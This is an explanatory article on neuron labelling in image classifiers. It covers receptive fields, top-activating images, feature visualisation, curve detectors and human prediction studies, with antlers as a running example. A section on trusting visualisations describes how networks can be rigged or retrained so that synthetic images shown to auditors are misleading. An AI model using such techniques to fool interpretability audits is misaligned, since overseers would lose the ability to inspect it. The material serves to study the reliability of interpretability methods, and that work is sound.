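# Matching single units of image classifiers to human visual concepts

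## What is a unit, and what would it mean for one to stand for "antler"?

Neuron labelling is the attempt to match single internal variables of a neural network to concepts that people have words for. In image classifiers, which sort photographs into categories, the concepts are visual, such as airplane, snow or antler. Neuron labelling is part of interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do.

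People design a classifier's training procedure, but they don't write a rule for recognizing antlers. If the trained network still contains a variable that rises when a picture shows antlers and stays low otherwise, that is a striking fact about learning and useful to anyone auditing the network. Researchers disagree about how many such variables exist, and much of the disagreement is about what should count as one.

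### From pixels to class scores

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional neural network passes this grid through a stack of layers, and each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines one such network, VGG-16, unit by unit. VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones.

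A neuron's basic step is a weighted sum. In an example from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a neuron in a fully connected layer receives the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and its learned weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives 0.666. An activation function then turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the neuron's output, called its activation, is 0.666. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the network's final answers less wrong.

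A convolutional layer does the same sum over a small window, 3 by 3 positions in VGG-16, and slides one set of weights (a filter) across the whole image, repeating the sum at every position p:

A(p) = max(0, b + Σ w(c, d) · x(c, p + d))

Here x holds the previous layer's values, c runs over that layer's channels, d runs over the nine positions in the window, w holds the learned weights and b is a learned constant. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, conv5_3, each sum has 4,608 terms, one for each of the nine positions in each of 512 channels. The filter's output is a grid of values called its activation map, with one value for each position where the filter is applied.

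A position deep in the network depends on a large patch of the photograph, called its receptive field. A value in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels, and a value in the second depends on 3 by 3 positions of the first, and therefore on 5 by 5 pixels. Between blocks of layers, the network also shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 group, which makes the receptive field grow faster. For an input of 224 by 224 pixels, the map in conv5_3 is only 14 by 14, and each position has a receptive field of 196 by 196 pixels. A bright spot on the map therefore shows only roughly where the cause lies. A unit that is active over a stag's head may be responding partly to the neck, or to the trees behind.

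To rank images by a unit's activation, a researcher pools each image's activation map into one number, usually its average or its peak. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses the average for the ResNet classifiers in its main tests, because those networks already average each map just before the final layer. Bau and colleagues use the peak when they turn a unit into a test for airplanes. The choice matters for something as small as an antler. Suppose that on a 14 by 14 map of a stag photograph, a unit reaches 20 at one antler tip and 0 everywhere else, while for a photograph of bare woodland it is 2 everywhere. The stag ranks higher by peak, 20 to 2, but the woodland ranks higher by average, 2 to about 0.1.

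The last layer's outputs, called class units, give one score per category, and the network's answer is the category with the highest score. The meaning of each class unit is fixed in advance, because training pushes the "ibex" output up on pictures that annotators labelled as ibex. Every other unit is hidden, and any meaning it has was acquired during training.

Research groups use slightly different terms. Feucht and Bau use "neuron" for a whole filter together with its map, and mention that some researchers call that a "channel" and keep "neuron" for a single position within it. The term "unit" avoids this ambiguity. It means one channel of a convolutional layer, including its map, or one neuron of a fully connected layer.

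A weighted combination of units, such as 0.7 of one plus 0.5 of another minus 0.2 of a third, is also a variable. It is called a direction because its weights define a direction in a space with one axis per unit. A single unit is the case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The network can use a mixture as easily as a single unit, since every class score is a weighted combination of the units in the last hidden layer, plus a constant. Units differ from other directions because the activation function cuts off negative values one unit at a time. This gives some reason to expect meaning to align with single units, but it doesn't guarantee it.

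Most training and testing uses two collections of photographs. The most common version of ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, mostly objects and animals, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*. Places365 sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "hangar" and "ski resort".

### One unit per concept, or many

A network that can tell antlers from everything else could, at one extreme, use a local code, in which each concept has its own unit. Neuroscientists half-jokingly call such a cell a grandmother cell, because it would respond to a person's grandmother and nobody else. A 2005 study by Quiroga and colleagues came close to reporting one. As Feucht and Bau summarise it, a cell in the hippocampus fired for pictures of the actor Halle Berry as Catwoman, for drawings of her and for her written name, but not for other famous actors. Feucht adds that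 these cells are contentious even in neuroscience, and that Gabriel Kreiman, a co-author of the study, now doubts this line of work.

In a distributed code, the opposite extreme, a pattern across many units represents each concept, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Barez and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton and others were already discussing the idea in 1986. A distributed code can represent more concepts with the same number of units. With 512 units, a strictly local code can represent 512 concepts, while a code that assigned each concept a pair of units could represent 130,816. But the code can be ambiguous when several concepts appear at once. If units 1, 2, 3 and 4 are all active, the picture might contain the concepts for pairs 1-2 and 3-4, or equally those for pairs 1-3 and 2-4.

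*Net2Vec* (2018) argues that a network usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts it may need for a complex scene, so its code must be at least partly distributed. WordNet, the lexical database behind ImageNet's labels, lends some support, with more than 80,000 noun entries against the 512 units of conv5_3. But a classifier with 365 scene labels may not need most of those nouns, and the argument concerns the layer as a whole, so it doesn't establish which concepts have to share units. A network could give antlers their own unit and represent all other concepts with shared units.

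Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which is direct evidence of crowding. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Sparse autoencoders are small extra networks meant to separate these features by rewriting a layer's activations as a few active features from a large set.

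### Why antlers are a hard case

"Antler" is clearly defined in biology but less clearly in photographs. Antlers are bony extensions of the skull in the deer family, which includes elk, moose and reindeer. Deer shed and regrow them every year, and in nearly every species only the males have them (female reindeer do too). Horns, which grow on cattle, goats and antelopes, are permanent and have a bony core covered in keratin. Very little of this is visible in a photograph, which shows a pair of pointed, usually branching shapes on top of a head, often with woodland behind.

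So a unit whose highest-ranked images are all stags could be tracking any of several things. It might respond just as strongly to horns, which pictures of impala would reveal. It might respond to branching shapes, in which case a leafless tree would also activate it. If it responds to deer heads, a doe or a buck that has recently shed its antlers will activate it too. If it responds to woodland, it will activate even with no animal in the picture. A picture of antlers on a living-room wall tests for the opposite error, where the unit fails to respond to antlers without a deer or forest around them.

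In practice, these neighbouring concepts do get mixed up. Zaigrajew and colleagues ran three automatic labelling methods on unit 255 of DINOv3, a vision transformer (a newer kind of network that cuts the image into patches), and got three different names. CLIP-Dissect, which chooses from 20,000 common English words, gave "elk". INVERT, whose vocabulary is based on ImageNet's classes, gave "antelope". Their own method, in which a language model proposes labels and an image generator illustrates them, gave "longhorned vehicle", with "canoe" as runner-up. Elk have antlers and antelopes have horns, so even the two sensible labels differ on whether the animal has antlers. "Longhorned vehicle" scored best. Generated pictures of it activated the unit more strongly than random photographs 95% of the time, against 76% for "elk" and 78% for "antelope". The unit may respond to long things that stick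 out, or it may be polysemantic, and the labels alone are not enough to tell.

None of ImageNet's 1,000 classes is an antlered animal, so the class list doesn't help with the word "antler". The full list on Hugging Face's card has no deer, elk, moose or reindeer, and "Norwegian elkhound" and "Scottish deerhound" are dogs. The closest entries are nine consecutive horned animals: ox, water buffalo, bison, ram, bighorn, ibex, hartebeest, impala and gazelle. ImageNet's *1000 synsets for Task 2*, the organisers' own list, includes the same nine.

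An ImageNet classifier therefore has no class unit for antlers or deer, so any antler unit would have to be a hidden one that emerged without a label. Bau and colleagues found a hidden unit of this kind in a VGG-16 trained on Places365 scenes, where unit 150 of conv5_3 learned to locate airplanes even though the dataset has no airplane label. But the training set included airfields, runways, hangars, landing decks and airport terminals, and airplanes are good evidence for most of those. It is much less clear which ImageNet classes antlers would help identify. Picking out horned animals helps with nine classes, so training seems more likely to produce a unit for horns, or for pointed things on heads in general, and antlers would probably activate it because they look similar.

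### Two conditions and five questions

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for saying that a part of a model, such as a unit, represents a concept. The first, coactivation, is that the part becomes active when the network receives instances of the concept. The second, functional role, is that removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. For example, a part represents addition if it is active each time the network adds, and if the network without it can no longer do sums that it used to get right. Both conditions can be met to different degrees, and Freiesleben treats perfect representation as the exception.

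The "part" can be a single variable or a combination of several, so a group of units or a direction would qualify as well as one unit. A network could therefore represent antlers well without having an antler unit.

Read literally, coactivation is too weak a criterion, because a unit that was active for every image would also be active for every antler. Freiesleben's broader account of concepts adds the missing condition that having a concept includes being able to tell where it does not apply. Barez and colleagues include both conditions in their example of a language-model neuron for "blue". The neuron is strongly active whenever the word is "blue" and stays near zero otherwise, and manipulating it shifts the output towards or away from blue-related concepts.

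For antlers, this breaks down into five questions.

- **Does the unit fire only for antlers?** The measure here is precision, the share of images above the unit's threshold that really show antlers. Precision depends on the base rate, meaning how common antlers are in the test images. In a collection with nine horned classes and no deer class, a unit could prefer antlers to horns and still have mostly horns above its threshold.
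- **Does it fire for all antlers?** Recall is the share of antler images that get above the threshold. A unit that responded only to moose in profile could have excellent precision and miss nearly every reindeer.
- **Does it keep doing so in new settings?** Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable piece of information, identifiable across different contexts. Good scores on photographs of stags in autumn woods say little about a line drawing, or a shed antler lying in the grass.
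- **Does the network use it that way?** The standard test is ablation, which sets the unit to zero and looks at what the network loses. The missing deer class makes this awkward, since functional role presupposes that antlers do some work in the predictions. If they do none, ablation has nothing to take away.
- **Is it the only such unit?** Freiesleben's definition does not demand this, but talk of "the antler unit" does. Bau and colleagues found that several concepts, airplane among them, matched more than one unit in conv5_3. Duplicates also muddy the ablation test, because the network may hardly suffer from losing one antler unit while another still works.

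Researchers who have taken a position fall roughly into two camps. Freiesleben describes Chris Olah and colleagues as perhaps the strongest proponents of the view that single units hold single concepts, and Bau and colleagues also defend meaningful units. *Curve Detectors*, an article from Olah's research programme, explains why this matters so much to their camp: if every neuron were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits, there would be a path to reverse-engineering the whole network.

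Among the sceptics, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argue that the field relies on intuition where it needs testable hypotheses, and they favour distributed representations. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues point to differences between network and human vision, such as networks' greater reliance on texture than on shape. Freiesleben accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts but thinks there is only very weak evidence that single units hold them. Freiesleben would be persuaded by a network whose individual units coactivate with human concepts, and in which removing those units destroys the concepts' role in its predictions.

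## What do a unit's most activating images show, and what do they hide?

The quickest way to find a candidate label for a hidden unit is to look at the photographs that activate it most. This requires only the trained network and a large collection of images, which don't need labels.

1. Run every image through the network and keep the unit's activation map for each one.
2. Reduce each map to one number, either its peak or its average.
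3. Sort the images by that number.
4. Look at the top of the list, with the active region marked or cropped out.
5. Look at the bottom of the list, and at random samples from the levels in between.

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) observe in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* that nearly every interpretability tool relies in some way on the images that most activate a unit. These images are a tiny sample. The top nine, for example, make up 0.018% of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set.

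### From a row of pictures to a label

A bright spot on an activation map gives only a rough location, so step 4 needs a way to find the pixels responsible. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, attached a second network, a "deconvnet", which runs the classifier's operations backwards. They set every activation in the layer to zero except the one they were studying, then sent that one back towards the pixels. Pooling discards the position of each value it keeps, so the method records those positions during the forward pass and later puts each value back where it came from, as the survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) explains. The output is a picture of the pattern that caused the activation in that photograph.

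Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, covered parts of images to find which pixels activated a unit. They used two networks with the same architecture, one trained on ImageNet and one on 2.4 million photographs of scenes, and picked each unit's most activating images from a mixed set of about 200,000. They moved an 11 by 11 pixel patch across each image in steps of 3 pixels and ran the roughly 5,000 resulting versions through the network. A large change in activation meant that the unit depended on the covered spot. By this measure, units in the last convolutional stage depended on a region about 70 pixels across, although their theoretical receptive fields were 195 pixels across. In a photograph of a stag, the smaller region might contain only the antlers, and the larger one half the animal.

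They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to say what each unit's images had in common. A worker saw the top 60 images, cut down to the active regions, and wrote a label in free text. The worker then marked the images that didn't fit the label and assigned the label to one of six groups, ranging from simple colours and lines up to whole scenes. To catch careless work, the researchers mixed in three images with strongly negative scores, which workers had to reject before they could submit. A unit's precision is the share of the 60 images that fit its label. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75% (more than 45 images), and the chart of which kinds of concept each layer contains includes only those units.

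The 75% measures how well a label fits one unit's images, not whether different raters would have chosen the same label. Zhou and colleagues did not offer it as the definition of a detector. The worker picks the label after seeing the images, which favours broad labels. If 30 of the 60 images show antlers and 50 show animals of some kind, "antler" scores 50% and "animal" scores 83%. The score covers only these 60 images, not those that activate the unit less.

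Their results do offer evidence about which concepts get units. In the last stage of the scene network, 15 units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, and each lamp unit responded most strongly to a particular type of lamp. The number of units per object correlated 0.84 with how often that object was the most useful one for telling scenes apart, but only 0.54 with how common the object was. If ImageNet networks follow the same pattern, they are less likely to have a dedicated antler unit, because no ImageNet class has antlers.

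Zhou and colleagues read a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues as suggesting that ImageNet networks represent objects with a distributed code rather than single units. Ranking images by how strongly they activate single units can't settle this, because every mixture of units also has its most activating images. Hamblin and colleagues rank images for mixtures in the same way as for single units. Even if one unit's top images look coherent, some mixture might give a more coherent set.

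### Nine deer heads

Suppose a hidden unit's top nine images all show the heads of stags against the sky. The unit could be responding to antlers, deer, forked shapes or any animal's head against the sky, and more pictures of the same kind won't show which. To tell these possibilities apart, we need images that fit some of them but not others.

| Image | Antler | Deer | Forked shape | Head against sky |
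|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doe lying in long grass | low | high | low | low |
| Shed antler on a wooden floor | high | low | high | low |
| Leafless branch against the sky | low | low | high | low |
| Horse's head against the sky | low | low | low | high |
| Stag in dense forest | high | high | high | low |

The shed antler and the leafless branch are the best pair of test images, since only the antler hypothesis predicts a high activation for the first and a low one for the second. An image of an ibex, whose horns curve without forking, would then test whether the unit also responds to horns. Changing one thing at a time also helps, for example by erasing the antlers from a photograph of a stag and comparing the activation before and after.

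Real units' responses will probably be graded. If a unit's activation is 20 for the stags, 15 for the shed antler and 9 for the branch, then "antler" is a better label than "forked shape", but the unit also partly detects forked shapes.

A unit's top images also depend on how common each concept is in the dataset. If horned animals far outnumber deer, a unit that prefers antlers could still have nine horned animals as its top images, and a viewer would see no sign that "horn" was the wrong label.

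### The middle and the bottom of the list

In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) plotted the 400 highest activations for a selection of units in VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers. Some units respond to almost all the images, so their curves stay nearly flat. Others respond strongly to the first few and much less to the rest. Someone who sees only a unit's top nine images can't tell which kind of unit it is, and the difference matters a lot when giving it a label like "antler".

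Rafegas and colleagues summarise a unit by averaging up to 100 of its top crops, weighted by activation. A sharp average means that the crops look alike, as they do for some dog-face units, and a blurry one means that they vary. They speculate that sharp averages correspond to a local code and blurry ones to a distributed code. But I expect antlers to be an exception, because they differ so much in shape and angle that even a unit that detects antlers perfectly could have a blurry average.

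The activation function sets a unit's negative totals to zero, so a large share of the images tie for last place in its ranking. To rank these images, researchers have to use the totals from before that step. Hamblin and colleagues did this for InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier from Google. In its first layer, the most inhibiting images look like opposites of the most activating ones. For example, a unit that responds to orange above black has black above orange at the bottom of its list. In late layers, the two ends of the list seem unrelated. This is because the network discards negative values, so making one image's total more negative than another's brings no benefit in training.

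Negative weights still matter because they stop a unit from responding to near misses. Hamblin and colleagues therefore look for "maximally tense" images, which excite and inhibit a unit at the same time. They split the unit's total into contributions from an earlier layer and add up the positive and negative ones separately. Suppose that for an antler unit, a leafless branch contributes +12 through its forks and −13 through its bark texture, while a blank wall contributes nothing. Both images have an activation of zero, but only the branch shows the negative weights cancelling the unit's response to forks.

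This works less well in deep layers, where an antler unit would most likely be. There, the images with the largest contributions are mostly the same across units, even though the units' most activating images differ. Superposition would produce that pattern, because features with overlapping directions excite and inhibit unrelated units. Two large contributions that cancel may therefore be interference unrelated to the concept.

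### Synthesising an image for a unit

Activation maximisation, also called feature visualisation, dispenses with the dataset. It starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation a(x), changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Done naively, this produces high-frequency patterns that nobody can recognize. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty R(x), called a regulariser, for images that don't look natural:

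x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)]

A common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, so the penalty removes speckle but allows a clean edge. Other methods blur the image slightly at each step or shift it at random (jitter). Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) compared several of these in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* and found that blurring washes out sharp edges. They judged the images made with total variation alone to look as good as those made with total variation and jitter.

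Synthesis has one advantage over ranking. Everything in a synthetic image is there because it raised the activation or because the regulariser favoured it, whereas photographs of stags include sky and woodland whether or not the unit responds to them. The disadvantage is that many units respond to several kinds of picture, which one synthetic image may not show clearly. The class unit for "grocery store", for example, has to respond both to rows of produce and to a shop front, and a single image may mix fragments of the two.

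Nguyen and colleagues handle this by choosing better starting points for the synthetic images. For a class unit, they take the roughly 1,300 training images of the class, group them into ten clusters by their activations in a late layer, and average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster. They then synthesize one image from each average. The ten images for "grocery store" include produce, a scene with a cashier and the building seen from the car park. For hidden units, they cluster the 1,000 validation images that activate the unit most. Units in the first two layers have no noticeable facets, but from the third layer on the facets differ more and more.

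A visualisation of one unit in the first fully connected layer looks like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activate the unit most include both, along with whales and sharks. The unit may respond to "something underwater", or it may combine several unrelated things, and two further visualisation methods did not settle which. The researchers set the number of facets by hand, so that number isn't a finding.

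### Antlers in a synthetic deer

In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) trained a VGG-16 to 84.9% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of photographs of only 32 by 32 pixels. They then synthesised images for the class units, using total variation as the regulariser, and saw wings in the airplane image, a cat's ears in the cat image and antlers in the deer image.

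In a second test, Miao and Matveev started from a photograph of a deer without large antlers and pushed it towards eight classes in turn. The "deer" and "horse" versions looked much alike, except that the deer had antlers. They conclude that the network may struggle to tell a deer from a horse when there are no antlers. This is plausible, but it is based on looking at the pictures. Counting the network's errors on antlerless deer and horses would test it directly. The 2018 survey calls this kind of subjectivity a major limitation of visualisation, since the judges are typically the people who developed the method.

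The image was synthesised for the "deer" class unit, whose meaning the training labels fixed in advance. Even if the image does contain antlers, it doesn't show that any single hidden unit detects them. The experiment shows that something antler-like raises the deer score, which is a weighted sum over the last hidden layer. One hidden antler unit with an activation of 10 and a weight of 1 would add 10 to the score. So would ten units for forks, curves and brown edges, each with an activation of 1 and a weight of 1. The synthetic image could look the same in both cases. To find an antler unit, someone would have to synthesise images for the hidden units one by one, and then test any candidate as with the shed antler and the branch.

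### Can the pictures be trusted?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a synthetic image can have nothing to do with how a unit responds to photographs. They began by rigging a network on purpose. Take a class unit F that responds to feathers and another unit D that responds to doughnuts, and add a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Then wire up a new unit A with a very large constant k:

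B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

A network can be altered so that a new unit responds to feathers in photographs, while the synthetic image made to activate it most shows a doughnut. An added classifier detects whether the input is a photograph or an image produced by activation maximisation. The new unit copies a feather unit in the first case and a unit whose synthetic image is a doughnut in the second. Geirhos and colleagues did this to the whole last layer of InceptionV1, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same synthetic image with no loss of accuracy. This second method needs no classifier, because synthetic images drive units far beyond the levels that photographs reach, and the added components stay inactive below those levels.

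*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes how to retrain an existing network so that the search for an image that strongly activates a unit ends at a picture the attacker chose. The method adds no parts that an auditor could find and changes the network's behaviour little. Photographs can mislead too, because earlier work by Nanfack and colleagues manipulated which natural images activated a unit most.

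All of this requires someone who wants to deceive. For research on honestly trained networks, a test by Geirhos and colleagues on an unmodified InceptionV1 matters more. If a synthetic image of a cat shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units on the way to the output as photographs of cats do. They compared the activations layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, so the activations for a synthetic cat were about as similar to those for a photograph of a cat as the activations for a photograph of a pizza were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

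This is good evidence that such images do not show how the network processes photographs. It is weaker evidence about labels for hidden units, because the check covers only one method of synthesis and only class units, which are the units whose correct labels are known.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that we can learn very little about a function's other values from its highest and lowest points, and no better regulariser can remove this limit. Suppose two units each look at the same two pixels, with values between 0 and 1. One computes 0.9 of the first pixel plus 0.1 of the second, and the other 0.1 of the first plus 0.9 of the second. Both peak at 1 when both pixels are on and reach 0 when both are off, so activation maximisation gives identical results. With only the first pixel on, however, one unit outputs 0.9 and the other 0.1.

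The proof shows that, for neural networks in general, no way of using a unit's extremes can guarantee a better prediction of its activation on a new image than always guessing the midpoint of the range. No such method can even guarantee a correct answer about whether the activation will be nearer the top or the bottom. This is a worst-case result. A misleading unit with the same extremes always exists, but the proof doesn't establish how often training produces one. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

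### Ten curve detectors

The ten curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1 are among the most closely studied single units. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give seven arguments that each detector responds to curves of a particular orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels. Only two of these arguments come from the detectors' most activating images, one from synthetic images and the other from photographs.

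Many of the photographs that most activate unit 379 show clocks, so those photographs alone would suggest the label "clock". To rule this out, researchers traced which units in the previous layer had contributed to each activation and synthesised an image from those contributions. The synthesised images showed the clock's curved edge but not the rest of it.

The team also looked at the whole range of activations. The unit is active in only 11% of cases. Strong activations occur with clean curves at the right orientation, and weak ones with curves that are too flat or slightly rotated. Totals near zero occur mostly with straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative totals with curves facing the wrong way. The lowest-ranked images for this early unit are therefore meaningful, unlike those for units in late layers.

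Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. The sample covered the activation range evenly, and his labels matched the activations well. Images that strongly activated the unit reliably contained a curve. It is less clear whether images with curves reliably activate the unit, because strong activations are so rare that most images labelled as curves fall where the unit is weakly active or silent. The team attributed this partly to labelling errors, so it published no precision and recall figures.

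As an alternative, the team weighted each activation level by its size times its frequency. An activation of 1,000 that occurs 0.1% of the time counts for twice as much as an activation of 10 that occurs 5% of the time. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output. The team considers that consistent with a curve detector plus noise and labelling errors, though a sceptic could fairly object that the other 45% is too much to explain that way.

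Drawn stimuli allow a cleaner test, because the experimenter controls everything in them. Simple drawings of curves raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, and the units tolerated changes of colour, brightness and radius. Sharp angles had a weaker effect, which grew as the team rounded them into arcs. When the team rotated a curve, one unit's activation fell as its neighbour's rose. But barely visible changes in a drawing could shift an activation by several standard deviations, so the units are more fragile than their label implies.

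The weights support the same reading. A curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before, through a 5 by 5 grid of weights. For simpler detectors with a similar orientation, the positive weights form a curve, so the unit adds up short pieces of arc along that curve. For those with the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account by using it to set the weights of a small network by hand. Their artificial units responded to drawn curves much as the originals do, across a range of radii and orientations.

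Olah and colleagues accept that all seven arguments could have missed some rare second cause of activation. They also think that a synthetic image and a set of photographs together are already quite strong evidence for a label, though Geirhos and colleagues would be less confident. The clocks are a reason for some caution about the photographs, at least when nobody has checked which part of them activates the unit.

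An antler unit would be harder to check this way. A short program can draw a curve at any angle, but antlers would need something like a three-dimensional model of a deer with removable antlers, and models of horns and branches for comparison. Olah and colleagues suggest using a three-dimensional model for dog heads, and say that synthetic tests take a lot of effort for high-level concepts. Even the curve detectors, which are only a few layers from the pixels, took the team months instead of the week they had expected.

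## Can people predict a unit's behaviour from its extreme images?

Researchers will spend months studying very few units, as they did with the curve detectors. A quicker check is to show people a unit's extreme images and ask them to predict how it responds to new ones.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with a forced choice between two photographs in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations*. In a trial for a hypothetical antler unit, one side of the screen might show nine of the unit's most activating images, all stags, and the other nine of its least activating images, all keyboards. Two new photographs, a moose and a typewriter, appear in the middle, and the participant picks the one they think activates the unit more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants don't have to name anything or know what a unit is. The researchers told lay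 participants only that a computer program had favourite images and that they should find another favourite.

### Photographs work better than synthetic images

In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units of InceptionV1. They chose correctly 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images made by activation maximisation. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance. The researchers included the photographs only as a baseline and did not expect them to help more than the synthetic images.

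A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, varied the number of reference images. People were 73% accurate with one highly activating photograph, compared with about 65% with one synthetic image. With nine images from each end of the ranking, accuracy was 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. Experts did no better than lay people. In the first experiment, people did not score significantly better on units picked for looking interpretable than on random ones, which is some reassurance that published examples aren't wildly unrepresentative.

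Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage here, because the new images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images, which I think is right for labelling. They also made the test as easy as they could, which is a more serious limitation. All the highly activating photographs came from the top 110 of 50,000, and the low option came from the bottom 20. Even so, Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and couldn't tell how the participants had done it.

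### Which part of the picture matters?

A participant can choose the moose over the typewriter without knowing what it is about the moose that activates the unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested for this knowledge in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. In one copy the square is where it lowers the activation most, and in the other it is where it leaves the activation highest. The participant picks the copy that activates the unit more. For an antler unit, this should be a copy with the stag's legs covered rather than its antlers.

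The study assigned each of its 323 crowd workers to one of five groups. Accuracy was 67% for workers who saw synthetic images, and between 66% and 67% for those who saw photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Workers who saw no reference images were 60% accurate, so studying a unit's extreme images improved people's predictions by only about seven percentage points.

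Simple rules of thumb did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible scored 63%, and so did choosing the copy whose covered patch had less variation. Two of the researchers took the test and beat the crowd workers by only 1 to 6 points, so the workers' carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. Accuracy varied by unit. People did well on one that apparently responds to yellow and black, but for most units they were at or just above chance.

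This makes it harder to justify labelling a unit "antler" when its extreme images all show stags. People can often tell which pictures activate a unit without knowing which part of the picture is responsible. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because a square that size could cover a stag's antlers, ears and forehead at once.

### Bigger networks and harder choices

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the original forced choice to compare nine networks. The researchers had some reason to expect larger networks to do better, since a network with more units has less need to pack several features into each one. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images. For each network,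 the researchers picked 84 units at random, and 30 people judged each unit.

With photographs as reference images, accuracy was around 80% for every network, and none beat InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old. If people either see the pattern or guess, 80% accuracy means they saw it in about 60% of trials and guessed correctly in half of the rest.

For two of the networks, the team then made the choice harder by taking the new photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, with matching positions at the low end. The reference images stayed the same. About 12,800 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images rank above the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply even at that level, and with synthetic reference images it fell nearly to chance. Units with high scores in the easy version did not always keep them in the harder ones.

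The harder version would be unfair if the less extreme photographs activated the unit for some unrelated reason. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore plotted the activations of 15 units and found one smooth peak for each, with no separate cluster near the top. They take this to mean that a unit behaves similarly across the range, but I don't think the plots show that. Suppose a unit's activation is around 20 for stags and anywhere from 5 to 15 for forked branches. The plot could still be smooth, but people who labelled the unit "stags" from its top images would fail on the branches, and anyone relying on that label needs to know this.

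### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program trained partly on human similarity judgments that rates how similar two images look.

Call the correct new image q⁺ and the other one q⁻, and call the unit's most and least activating reference images E⁺ and E⁻. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between an image and a set. The program calculates

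D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

and a positive D means that it favours the right image. If the moose scores 0.6 for similarity to the stags and 0.2 for similarity to the keyboards, while the typewriter scores 0.3 and 0.5, then D is 0.4 − (−0.2) = 0.6. An S-shaped function converts D into a probability of choosing correctly, and the unit's score is the average of that probability over 20 trials.

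Across units, these scores correlate at 0.80 with the human scores, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. The team also used the program to pick the 42 untested units predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest in each of two networks, and 236 new participants did much better on the easy ones.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91 (InceptionV1), and more accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.5). The best units score about 0.95 in almost every network. Most of the difference between networks comes from a tail of low-scoring units, which in some networks forms a separate cluster just above 0.5. A network's average is therefore a poor predictor of any one unit's score, and a candidate antler unit could be in the tail even if the average is high.

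DreamSim predicts human scores about as well as any method could, even though it only compares pictures and never produces a word. This suggests that the forced-choice test largely measures whether a unit's top images look like each other and unlike its bottom images, which is a much weaker property than sharing a concept. An untrained ResNet-50 supports this reading. Its weights are random, but its units still score above chance, apparently because many of them respond to colour.

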